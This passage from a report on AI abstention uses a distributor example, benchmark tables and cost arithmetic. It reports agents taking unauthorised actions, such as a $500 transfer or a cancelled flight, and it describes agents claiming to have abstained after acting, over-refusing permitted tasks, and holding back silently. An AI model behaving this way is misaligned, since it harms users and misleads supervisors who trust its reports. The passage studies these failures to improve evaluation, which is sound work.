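| GLM-5 | 82.5% | 61.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 78.3% | 59.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 63.1% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 83.8% | 50.1% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.7% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 52.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

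Every model except Claude Opus 4.7 was better at acting than at abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tied for the lead, as each passed about the same number of pairs that the other failed (35 and 36), but they made different mistakes. Gemini completed nine in ten clear tasks, but it went ahead with about one in six of the tasks it should have left alone, and held back on about another sixth without telling the user. Opus correctly handled more of the tasks it should have left alone, but failed almost a quarter of the clear ones.

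When a model could do a task, it was no more likely to leave that task undone when it should. Within each model, passing one version of a pair was almost uncorrelated with passing the other (−0.10 on average), so paired accuracy is close to the product of the other two columns.

The best score is about 60%, but scores vary with the judge and with the software that connects the model to its tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.2% with GLM-5 as the judge and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With different software, Opus 4.7 reached 64.1% and Kimi K2.5 rose from 33.5% to 45.4%. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little.

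The newest of these models date from spring 2026, and developers have released others since, but a later model isn't necessarily better at abstaining. Paired accuracy fell from 49.6% for GPT-5 to 40.6% for GPT-5.1 and did not recover until GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse than V3.2.

### Conflicting evidence is the hardest case

The reasons for abstaining fall into eight scenarios. The examples in the table are invented for the distributor, and the scores are averages over the 17 models.

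| Scenario | Example | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The agent must check the stock but has no access to it | 67% |
| Tool failure | The stock system returns an error | 56% |
| Risk found along the way | The order turns out to be under a legal hold | 55% |
| Missing detail | The order has no delivery date | 51% |
| Unclear instruction | "Move the shipment" could mean its date or its port | 39% |
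| High stakes | The instruction is to cancel every open order | 36% |
| Contradictory instructions | Send the part by air, but spend nothing on freight | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The carrier and the port give different dates | 28% |

Four of these involve ambiguous inputs: a missing detail, an unclear instruction, contradictory instructions and conflicting evidence. The models averaged 38% on those four and 54% on the others. An error message is hard to overlook, but an agent will notice that two dates conflict only if it compares them.

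In one task, the agent had to reconcile a person's heart-rate data with location records. Two of the records put the person, who was supposedly on foot, at places about 7 km apart within ten minutes. None of the models that Liu and colleagues examined on this task flagged the conflict. Some ran a checking tool that compared only the times, then reported that everything matched. The distributor could easily create the same problem with a "verify shipment" tool that confirms a container number but not the arrival date.

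In the three scenarios where the reason to abstain appears only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned a result revealing that reason to the agent. In another 23% the reason never appeared, and in 3% the agent acted before it could have seen it, so giving the agent better data would help with only a minority of these failures.

Agents were also no more careful when a mistake would change something. When they should have abstained, they refused or asked a question in 63% of action tasks and 62% of report tasks. A selection rule that weighed the consequences of mistakes would have treated the two kinds of task differently.

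### Acting first and objecting afterwards

Checking both the agent's action and its reply distinguishes failures that a single score would combine. Tasks where the agent should have abstained had four outcomes.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent held back and said so | 59.9% |
| The agent held back but didn't say so | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
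| The agent acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

In a travel task with contradictory rebooking instructions, seven models cancelled the existing flight before pointing out the contradiction. This left the traveller without a flight. A supervisor who read only the reply might think the agent had behaved cautiously.

Models rarely act and then claim to have held back, but this is common for some of them. GPT-5.1 did it in 10.1% of the action tasks it should have declined, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%. In one case, both posted an unauthorised $500 transfer after acknowledging that the required verification tool was missing. GPT-5.4 made a related mistake when it described a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

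A harmless result doesn't prove that the agent held back. Three models, GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to send $5 million from a personal account. The transfer failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33.

The most debatable failures are those in which the agent held back without saying so. If Liu and colleagues had given these full credit, the best paired accuracy would have risen to 74.7%. Their stricter scoring is right for the distributor, because a planner who hears nothing may assume that the agent has booked the flight, and by Wednesday the fallback has taken effect.

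### Finding ambiguity on request

Models do much better when asked to look for ambiguity. Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote 30 management scenarios, ten each for strategic, tactical and daily operational decisions. Each contained three of these four kinds of ambiguity: uncertain context, an undefined term such as "highly effective", a contradiction, and wording with two readings. They gave four models this list, with examples, and told them to name exactly three kinds for each scenario.

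| Model | Kinds named correctly | Scenarios with all three right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 26 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92.2% | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.8% | 19 of 30 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | 83.3% | 15 of 30 |

The middle column overstates how well the models did, because anyone who names three of the four kinds must get at least two right, and random choices would average 75%. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is more informative because random choices would get only seven or eight scenarios completely right. The models found almost all the contradictions and undefined terms but had more trouble with wording, where DeepSeek found 12 of 22 cases and GPT-5.1 found 14.

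The study can't show whether the models would have noticed any of this unprompted. It also has no unambiguous scenarios, so the rate of false abstentions is unknown, though a model required to find three problems would presumably list three even for an order that had none.

Next, three management experts answered the clarifying questions that Gemini had written. Gemini then made a decision for each of three versions of every scenario, with all three ambiguities, one, or none left in. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the decisions from 1 to 5. The average score for respecting the stated constraints rose from 3.15 with three ambiguities to 4.53 with none. Scores for justification and for agreement with the recommendation also rose significantly.

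Scores for how easily a manager could carry out the advice didn't change significantly. Advice based on guesses looked about as practical as advice based on answers, so a planner can't treat a confident, detailed plan as a sign that the request was clear.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Sixteen practising managers scored a sample of ten decisions, and their ranking broadly agreed with Claude's, but their average score was 4.58, compared with Claude's 3.53. Managers might notice less of a difference than the scores suggest. In the one example published in full, about the launch of an AI companion, Gemini recommended the same option before and after clarification, but clarification removed guesses about future regulation from its reasoning and added a 30-day deadline to its plan.

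### Accepting a flawed instruction

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also put a flawed instruction into each of three scenarios without asking the models to look for it. One defined "broad market adoption" of a global product as 100 users in the first month. Another required half of all bottle customers to switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed at 100%. The third was to invent the cause of an incident so that a report would be ready on time.

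| Flaw | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal far too low | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Impossible sales target | Objected, then complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invented cause | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

Twelve answers, with only one scenario for each flaw, are too few to rank the models. But DeepSeek, which had identified 21 of the 22 planted contradictions when the researchers asked for them, produced a plan for an arithmetically impossible target in this test. A distributor that wants objections should ask for them in a separate step before asking for a plan.

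### Do models abstain more when errors cost more?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to the price of a mistake. Each prompt stated the scoring rule: one point for a right answer, a loss of $\lambda$ points for a wrong one, and zero for abstaining. The model also had to state its confidence $c$. The expected score for answering is $c - (1-c)\lambda$, so answering is worthwhile only when

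$$c \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of $d = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when the penalty for an error is 1 point, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100. A model that is 80% confident should answer when the penalty is 1 point. Answering would lose an average of 1.2 points at a penalty of 10, and 19.2 at a penalty of 100.

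The researchers tried penalties of up to 100 on ten models, most of them smaller or cheaper versions from 2025. The questions came from a graduate-level science test, a set of school mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard expert questions. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed, and they kept answering almost every question.

The next table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide each score by $1+\lambda$ to make scores under different penalties comparable. The last column shows what the results would have been if a separate program had applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence.

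| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the stated confidence | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |

Applying the threshold outside the model improved the score of all ten models. Still, every score in the last column is at or below zero, the score a program would get by refusing every question. The threshold relied on the models' stated confidence, which was much too high. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across the ten models. GPT-5-nano scored closest to zero largely because it stated the lowest confidence, so the threshold withheld most of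 its answers.

On the hardest questions, these models therefore overstated their confidence, and their decisions didn't follow even the confidence they stated. Wang and colleagues emphasise the second fault, but fixing it alone would still leave a distributor with a losing system. The threshold made less difference on the science test, where the models were right far more often. Gemini 3 Flash went from 0.37 to 0.39 over all penalties.

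The models may have kept answering partly because the prompt also included an instruction to give their best answer. A second version added an instruction to abstain if their confidence was too low. This made almost no difference, so the wording is a less likely explanation, although the second version still included the request for a best answer.

### What an instruction to hold back achieves

Instructions worked much better on agents. Liu and colleagues reran the whole benchmark on three models, adding one of two instructions. The mild one was a single sentence that allowed the agent to ask or decline if it couldn't do the task correctly. The strict one required the agent to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

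| Model | Added instruction | Correct when it should abstain | Paired accuracy | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | mild | 65.5% | 55.6% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | strict | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | mild | 58.4% | 47.8% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | strict | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
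| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | mild | 87.7% | 55.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | strict | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

With a paragraph of instructions, Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than every model in the original ranking. Some of that gain may be luck or a difference in how the model was running, since two repeat runs without the paragraph scored 44.0% and 46.4%. The strict version was also written with knowledge of the eight scenarios, which a real firm wouldn't have. The mild version is closer to what a careful firm might write without that knowledge.

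Both additions made Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, perform worse. Under the strict version, it abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out.

A measure from signal detection theory explains the difference. Let $h$ be the share of "should abstain" tasks on which the agent abstains and $f$ its share of false abstentions. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

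$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(h) + z(f)\,]$$

$d'$ measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of task apart, much like the quality of a ranking. $c$ measures how strongly the agent leans towards acting, much like a threshold, and is unrelated to the stated confidence above. For Opus 4.7, the strict version moved $c$ from 0.01 to −0.65 and left $d'$ almost unchanged, at 1.73 and 1.77, so the instruction only made the model more reluctant to act. For Gemini 3 Flash, $c$ fell from 0.85 to 0.24 and $d'$ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the model became both more reluctant to act and better at telling the tasks apart.

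### The price in false abstentions

Half the benchmark's tasks contain a reason to abstain, so its results overstate the value of caution in most offices. Suppose only 20 of the distributor's next 1,000 requests contain one. Compared with no added instruction, the strict version would make Gemini 3 Flash abstain correctly on about 6 more of those 20 requests and wrongly on about 60 more of the other 980. There would be about ten needless interruptions for each mistake avoided with Gemini 3 Flash, and about 77 with Opus 4.7.

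If a mistake costs $10,000 and each interruption requires a $500 review, the firm can afford up to 20 interruptions for each mistake prevented. The strict instruction would save money with Gemini 3 Flash but lose money with Opus 4.7. A firm should therefore measure how often its agent already abstains before telling it to be more careful.

An external confidence threshold, like Chow's rule, withholds some right answers along with the wrong ones. If the model's stated confidence is calibrated and the penalty for an error is 10, the threshold withholds about ten right answers for each error it prevents among borderline cases. If the model is overconfident, the threshold withholds fewer right answers but lets through more errors than the firm intended.

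Gemini 3 Flash was tested in both experiments. It abstained far more often when the instruction mentioned missing information and unclear details, but raising a numerical penalty had little effect on its answers. The tasks differ too much for a firm conclusion, but models may follow an instruction to look for a particular defect more readily than they weigh a numerical penalty. If so, the distributor could ask the model to list missing dates and conflicting reports, and use ordinary software to weigh the penalties. That software would need a tested confidence score, such as the agreement among repeated answers, rather than the model's stated confidence percentage.

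None of this prevents an agent from cancelling a flight before it has read the rest of the instruction. To prevent that, the firm has to restrict what the agent can do. According to Liu and colleagues, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian proposed a checkpoint in 2026 that blocks an action when a detail, a verification or the authority to act is missing, then sends the case for clarification, a check or handover. At the distributor, the booking software could refuse any request that lacks a delivery date, a current port report or, above a certain price, a planner's approval. This rule will also stop some sound urgent bookings, but the firm can easily count these false abstentions because the software can log every refusal with the field that caused it.

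## How is an abstaining system tested before and during use?

A designer can make an abstaining system's error rate almost as low as they like by having it decide fewer cases. If the distributor's system decided only the easiest container each week, it might go years without a mistake, but the planners would still do nearly all the work.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tests language models on scientific claims. It assumes that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one, and that abstaining carries no penalty. Without that penalty, no system can score better than one that never answers, so the paper's comparisons make sense only at a fixed coverage, where each system answers the same share of claims.

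A test should therefore also count false abstentions, in which the system withheld an answer that was right. The system has to log each withheld answer where the reviewer can't see it, so that the distributor can check it once the ship docks. Abstaining may still have been the best decision in some of these cases, such as when a container had a 50% chance of delay and the withheld guess happened to be right. *CHASE* (2026) uses simulated data in which the researchers know which inputs are ambiguous, so it can check whether the abstentions fall on those inputs. The distributor has no such labels and can only count the right answers that were withheld.

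Unresolved cases need a separate count, because an error rate that leaves them out makes waiting look better than it is, as it did in the road simulation. The time to each decision also matters. The share of handed-over containers that somebody decides on before their own last flight is a better measure than the average time, which doesn't show whether the decisions came before the flights left.

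### The cost of 1,000 containers

Suppose the distributor tests a forced system and an abstaining one on the same 1,000 containers. The reviewers make no mistakes for now.

| | Forced system | Abstaining system |
|---|---|---|
| Containers the system decides | 1,000 | 800 |
| False alarms | 90 | 30 |
| Missed delays | 30 | 10 |
| Error rate on decided containers | 12% | 5% |
| Needless flights at $2,000 | $180,000 | $60,000 |
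| Missed delays at $10,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Reviews at $500 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $480,000 | $260,000 |

Whether abstaining was worthwhile depends on the price of a review, not just on the fall in the error rate from 12% to 5%. Excluding reviews, the abstaining system costs $160,000, which is $320,000 less than the forced one. With 200 reviews, abstaining saves money as long as each costs less than $1,600.

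If both systems use the same model, the 200 withheld answers included 60 false alarms and 20 missed delays. The other 120 were correct, so 60% of the reviews were false abstentions, but the distributor still saved a lot of money by abstaining. Sending all 1,000 containers to review would cost $500,000, more than never abstaining.

If the reviewers miss ten delays, the total cost rises by $100,000 to $360,000 and the break-even price of a review falls to $1,100. The standard measures, coverage and the error rate on decided containers, stay at 80% and 5%. Reviewers who misjudged those containers may need better evidence. If nobody had reached the ten containers before the flight left, the total cost would be the same, but the remedy would be an earlier handover or more staff.

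Missed delays are rare and expensive, so luck has a large effect on the test result. A system that misses an average of 10 delays per 1,000 containers in the long run will miss between 5 and 16 in about 94% of tests of 1,000 containers. The difference in cost between 5 and 16 misses is $110,000, half of the $220,000 that the abstaining system originally saved.

### The risk–coverage curve

The calculation above tests a single threshold. To see the effect of every threshold, a tester can sort the cases from highest to lowest confidence, accept them one at a time in that order, and plot the selective risk against the coverage after each addition. With a good ranking, this risk–coverage curve stays low at first and rises to the forced error rate at full coverage.

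A firm with a fixed number of reviewers needs only one point on the curve, such as the risk at 80% coverage. A fair comparison between a confidence threshold and a model trained to abstain also requires a fixed coverage. Because a trained model may have only one coverage level, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compares the two methods when both answer the same share of questions.

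Researchers who compare methods usually want a single number for the whole curve. The most common is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident of $n$ cases,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Franc and colleagues interpret this area as the expected selective risk if someone picked the required coverage at random, with every level equally likely. No firm picks its coverage that way. For example, the distributor will never run a system that decides only 5% of containers, but the area gives that level as much weight as 80%.

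### Why the area can favour the worse system

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can be less accurate than another and rank its answers worse, yet have a better AURC. In an invented example of this, systems P and Q each rank ten containers from most to least confident. P is wrong about the 1st, 9th and 10th, and Q is wrong about the 4th, 5th, 6th and 10th.

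| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 10% coverage | 100% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 20% | 40% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Selective risk at 100% coverage | 30% | 40% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Average generalised risk (lower is better) | 13% | 19% |

P makes fewer errors than Q and ranks its answers better, with a right answer given higher confidence than a wrong one in 67% of pairs, against 62.5% for Q. P also has the lower risk at every coverage from 50% up, where the distributor would run it. Q has the better AURC because P's most confident answer is wrong, which makes P's error rate 100% when the system accepts one container, 50% when it accepts two, and 33% when it accepts three. With ten cases, a mistake at the top of the ranking adds 29 times as much to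 AURC as one at the bottom.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the errors by all the cases instead of only the accepted ones, and call the result the generalised risk. At 80% coverage, P has one wrong commitment among ten containers, so its generalised risk is 10%. Averaging over all coverage levels gives their replacement measure, AUGRC, on which P scores better. In a large sample, AUGRC is the probability that, for two cases drawn at random, the system is wrong on both, or wrong on one and more confident about that one than about the other.

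The choice of measure often matters. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On one set of photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking its answers by confidence. Four confident errors out of 446 shaped the better method's curve up to about 27% coverage. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can penalise a good system for the labellers' mistakes.

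Another complaint is that AURC mixes accuracy with ranking. As Jürgens and colleagues point out, a model that is often wrong has a high AURC even if it ranks its answers perfectly. They therefore rescale it so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1:

$$\text{relative AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

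*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses the same scale for language models that operate other software. Traub and colleagues object that rescaling does not remove the excessive weight on confident errors. The example supports their objection, because P scores 1.10, worse than random, even though it orders two thirds of the pairs correctly.

Published areas may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) averages over a range of coverage that starts at one case instead of zero, which makes its values slightly larger. It also warns that pooling the results of several test rounds can give a noticeably different area from averaging the areas from each round, because confidence scores were rescaled separately in each round.

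The dispute over areas under the curve matters less to the distributor than performance at the coverage levels where it has enough staff to review the abstentions. Traub and colleagues still use the risk at a fixed coverage to judge a particular application, and they suggest limiting the area to the relevant range when some coverage levels are ruled out.

### Putting a price on refusals

None of these areas, as usually computed, distinguishes a $10,000 error from a $2,000 one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, built a test for language models that does. It has 15,000 questions, half of which call for a refusal because, for example, a detail is missing or a premise is false. A right answer or a justified refusal earns one point. A wrong answer to question $i$ costs $L_i$ points, depending on how much harm it could do, and a needless refusal costs $C$ points. A model that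 is right with probability $p$ should answer an answerable question when

$$p \ge \frac{L_i - C}{1 + L_i}$$

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points, a needless refusal 2, and any other outcome none, the model should answer when it is at least 83% sure. If the penalty for a needless refusal rises to 8, the threshold falls to about 56%.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 75% against 61% for the older GPT-5, but its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's because it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused. Three models with almost the same accuracy on answerable questions, between 60.5% and 61%, had overall scores of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting a model reason for longer before answering always made it more accurate on answerable questions and worse at refusing.

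The models' ranking barely changed when the penalty for a needless abstention was between 0.5 and 4 points, but it changed substantially at 16 points and above, with a high penalty favouring models that attempt more questions. Anyone who ranks abstaining systems therefore chooses a penalty for needless abstentions, even if they never state it. Paired accuracy, which gives a score of zero to an agent that always acts or always refuses, also implies a penalty.

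The harm scores are rough. Language models judged which of four questions would lead to the most harm if answered badly and which to the least, and 25 people did the same for 1,500 questions. The models' rankings and the people's correlated at 0.71. The test also favours cautious models more than most offices would, because half its questions call for a refusal.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

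Testers compute every curve and area by sorting test cases whose answers they already have. *CUSP* (2026), which uses a similar area, cautions that this measure alone does not demonstrate a working abstention policy. A live system receives one case at a time and needs its threshold set in advance. If a tester tries many thresholds and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck.

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, avoids this by choosing thresholds before using the test data. The dataset contains 47,837 IT service desk tickets, each in one of eight categories, such as hardware or access rights. Gupta trained classifiers on 33,486 tickets, chose their thresholds on another 4,784, and tested each choice once on the remaining 9,567. The penalty is 0 for sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for having a person sort it, and 5 for sending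 it to the wrong team.

The main example is a simple classifier that weighs the words and word pairs in a ticket. Of the five confidence thresholds Gupta had listed in advance, 60% had the lowest cost on the second set of tickets. The next table shows the cost of each threshold on the test set, along with the costs of always routing and always handing over.

| Policy | Tickets routed automatically | Right among those | Cost per ticket |
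|---|---|---|---|
| Always route | 100% | 84.7% | 0.763 |
| Route at 50% confidence or more | 81.0% | 92.1% | 0.510 |
| **Route at 60% or more (chosen)** | 70.5% | 95.0% | 0.472 |
| Route at 70% or more | 60.1% | 96.8% | 0.494 |
| Route at 80% or more | 48.7% | 98.2% | 0.556 |
| Route at 90% or more | 33.7% | 99.4% | 0.673 |
| Always hand over | 0% | – | 1.000 |

The chosen policy costs 38.1% less than always routing (95% interval 35.7% to 40.4%) and less than half as much as always handing over. About 60% of the handovers were false abstentions, the same share as in the container example.

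For these costs, Chow's rule would have set the threshold at 80%, which would have been more expensive because the classifier was underconfident. The published figures imply that it was right about 85% of the time on tickets where its stated confidence was between 60% and 70%, so the break-even point was close to a stated confidence of 60%. Choosing the threshold on separate data corrected for the poor calibration.

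Gupta repeated the procedure with three other trained classifiers, and abstaining cut the cost of each by 35% to 37%. The most accurate was DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained further on the tickets. When it had to route every ticket, its cost was 0.615 per ticket, which was higher than that of the simple classifier with an option to abstain.

The best of four other language models, which got only instructions and at most 24 examples, was right on 47.7% of a sample of 1,000 tickets, against 87.9% for DistilBERT. Gupta corrected the models' stated confidence using separate tickets, then applied the 80% break-even point. In seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, the system handed over every ticket. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 routed 19 tickets, all correctly, and saved 1.9% compared with always handing over. If systems were compared only by their error rate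 on routed tickets, Haiku's 0% would beat every trained classifier.

The comparison favours the trained classifiers, which had learned from more than 33,000 labelled tickets, while the prompts given to the other models didn't explain what the categories meant. The poor result reflects those prompts as much as the models.

The costs are invented, but in a later check with 16 combinations of costs, the policy chosen in advance beat both always routing and always handing over in 14. More seriously, Gupta assumes that human sorting is always right and always costs the same. If a person's mistake also cost 5, people could get just under 20% of the handed-over tickets wrong before the chosen policy lost its advantage over always routing. The split into training and test tickets was also random, so the test can't show whether the threshold would still work if employees sent different kinds of requests.

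### Testing the person and the system together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, judge the whole arrangement of people and AI by its reliability, the amount of human oversight it needs, and its cost. If the system decides a share $c$ of cases and is right on a share $a$ of them, and reviewers are right on a share $a_h$ of the rest, the reliability is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

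For the 1,000 containers, the forced system's reliability is 88%. The abstaining system's reliability is 96% with perfect reviewers and 95% when reviewers miss ten delays. Those ten delays lower reliability by only one point but cost $100,000, so reliability can't replace a cost calculation when some errors are much worse than others. For this reason, READY lets a firm add a separate limit on losses.

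The steps follow a strict order, as in Gupta's procedure. The firm sets a reliability target, then uses one set of cases to find the cheapest policy that meets it. It then freezes the policy and tests it on new cases. The policy passes only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability is above the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and low-confidence verdicts counted as referrals to a clinician. The target was 76%. The table gives the results for five of the 16 systems.

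| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | can't pass |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

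Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more reviews because its confidence predicts its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 needs the fewest reviews, but it fails because only its estimated reliability, and not the lower bound of that estimate, is above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five levels of confidence, which left so few thresholds that it could pass only by sending everything to a person.

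The same coarseness makes the review shares somewhat arbitrary. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 are equally accurate, and Qwen ranks its answers better. Yet Qwen needed reviews for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold made it far more reliable than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

They also chose each threshold to beat the target by five percentage points on the first set of cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the policies met the target on new cases. Without this margin, only 46% did, because a threshold chosen to meet a target exactly can do so partly by luck.

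The results assume that reviewers get 90% of cases right, but no clinician reviewed any of them. The last column of the table gives the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still pass. GPT-5.6 Luna would fail if reviewers were even slightly less accurate than assumed. Handed-over cases are often hard for people too, as in the wildlife study, so a firm should measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases its system hands over.

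### Four ways to run a test

Chatrath and colleagues explain that a firm can test an abstention policy by replaying saved cases if the system finishes its answer first and the policy only decides whether to accept it. If a person's intervention changes what happens next, the firm has to run the policy or simulate it.

The distributor can replay past records to test the system's decisions to wait, but not its decisions to ask a customer. Port reports arrive whether or not the system is waiting for them, so a replay with accurate time stamps can show what it would have decided on Tuesday night. The records can't contain a customer's answer to a question that nobody asked. A simulation can supply one if someone has a reasonable idea of how customers answer.

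A firm can also run the system silently on live containers. The system logs its decisions, but planners don't see them and work as before. In a staged release, planners use the system for only some containers.

| Test | What it can reveal about delay | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | How long the system would have waited for reports that arrived anyway | How quickly people reply or finish a review |
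| Simulation | How a queue would grow under conditions the firm has never had | Whether the assumed reply and review times are realistic |
| Silent running | How late live data arrive, and at what hours abstentions bunch together | How planners react to a handover |
| Staged release | How long real reviews and replies take | How long the queue becomes at full volume |

A replay is unreliable if it gives the system information that was not yet available at the time. Databases often overwrite an old arrival estimate with a newer one, so Monday's record may contain an estimate the carrier gave on Thursday. Silent running avoids this because the system can use only what has arrived. It also produces a real sequence of timed abstentions that the distributor can feed into a simulated queue. The simulation's remaining weakness is its assumed review time, which the distributor can measure in a small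 staged release.

Only a staged release can show whether planners take a blank as a sign that nothing is wrong. Neither silent running nor a replay that assumed perfect reviewers would have revealed the extra treatments that clinicians missed.

### Surges of related cases

A system can pass all four tests and still fail during a strike. Suppose the 1,000 containers arrive over a five-day week, so 40 a day go to review. Three reviewers who each handle 16 a day can review 48, and the queue stays short. One morning, a strike adds 40 containers from the same port to the queue. At the end of the day, 32 are still waiting, and because the team can review only eight extra containers a day, it needs four more days to catch up.

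If the last flight leaves the next morning, the fallback determines what happens to those 32 containers. If they are all strike containers with a 50% chance of delay, booking no flights has an expected cost of $160,000, almost three quarters of what the abstaining system saved on all 1,000 containers. Booking all 32 has an expected cost of $32,000. A test at the average workload would never have used the fallback.

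A staged release can hide a surge in reviews. If the distributor uses the system on a random one in ten containers, the strike adds about four reviews to the usual four, and a single reviewer finishes them in half a day. Releasing the system port by port keeps related containers together, so a strike at one of those ports produces its full surge of reviews. But ports differ in other ways, which makes it harder to compare the system with current practice. Even full use in real conditions can leave a system untested in the most severe events. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages before the San Francisco blackout.

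The most direct remedy is to replay the worst days on record in their original order, with the actual number of reviewers on duty. A random split would shuffle the cases and spread a strike evenly over the year. If the records contain no strike, the distributor can simulate one by taking 40 past containers bound for one port, replacing their port reports with contradictory ones, and releasing them to the system within an hour. The test should measure how many containers are still undecided when their flights leave, and whether anyone notices that the undecided cases share a cause.

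Related cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. Forty containers in one strike provide little more evidence about strikes than a single container would, because the same event determines whether they are all late. Chatrath and colleagues require the confidence bound to treat such a cluster as a unit. A test on 1,000 containers that includes two strikes therefore provides fairly good evidence about ordinary weeks but very little about strikes.

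### Checks after launch

How much retesting a system needs after a change depends on what changed. In READY, if the firm changes the price of reviews or the target, it only has to recalculate the results from saved runs. If it changes its definition of a correct decision, it can rescore those runs, provided they contain everything the new definition needs. After a material change to the model, its tools or the kind of cases it receives, the firm has to run the system again on new cases.

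The distributor should also compare false abstentions between ports, carriers and customers. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people service while its accuracy stays high. The same could happen by accident if one customer's orders come in an unusual format. That customer would wait for a review every time, but overall coverage would hardly change.

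## How far has abstention been tested in supply-chain forecasting, customs and stock alerts?

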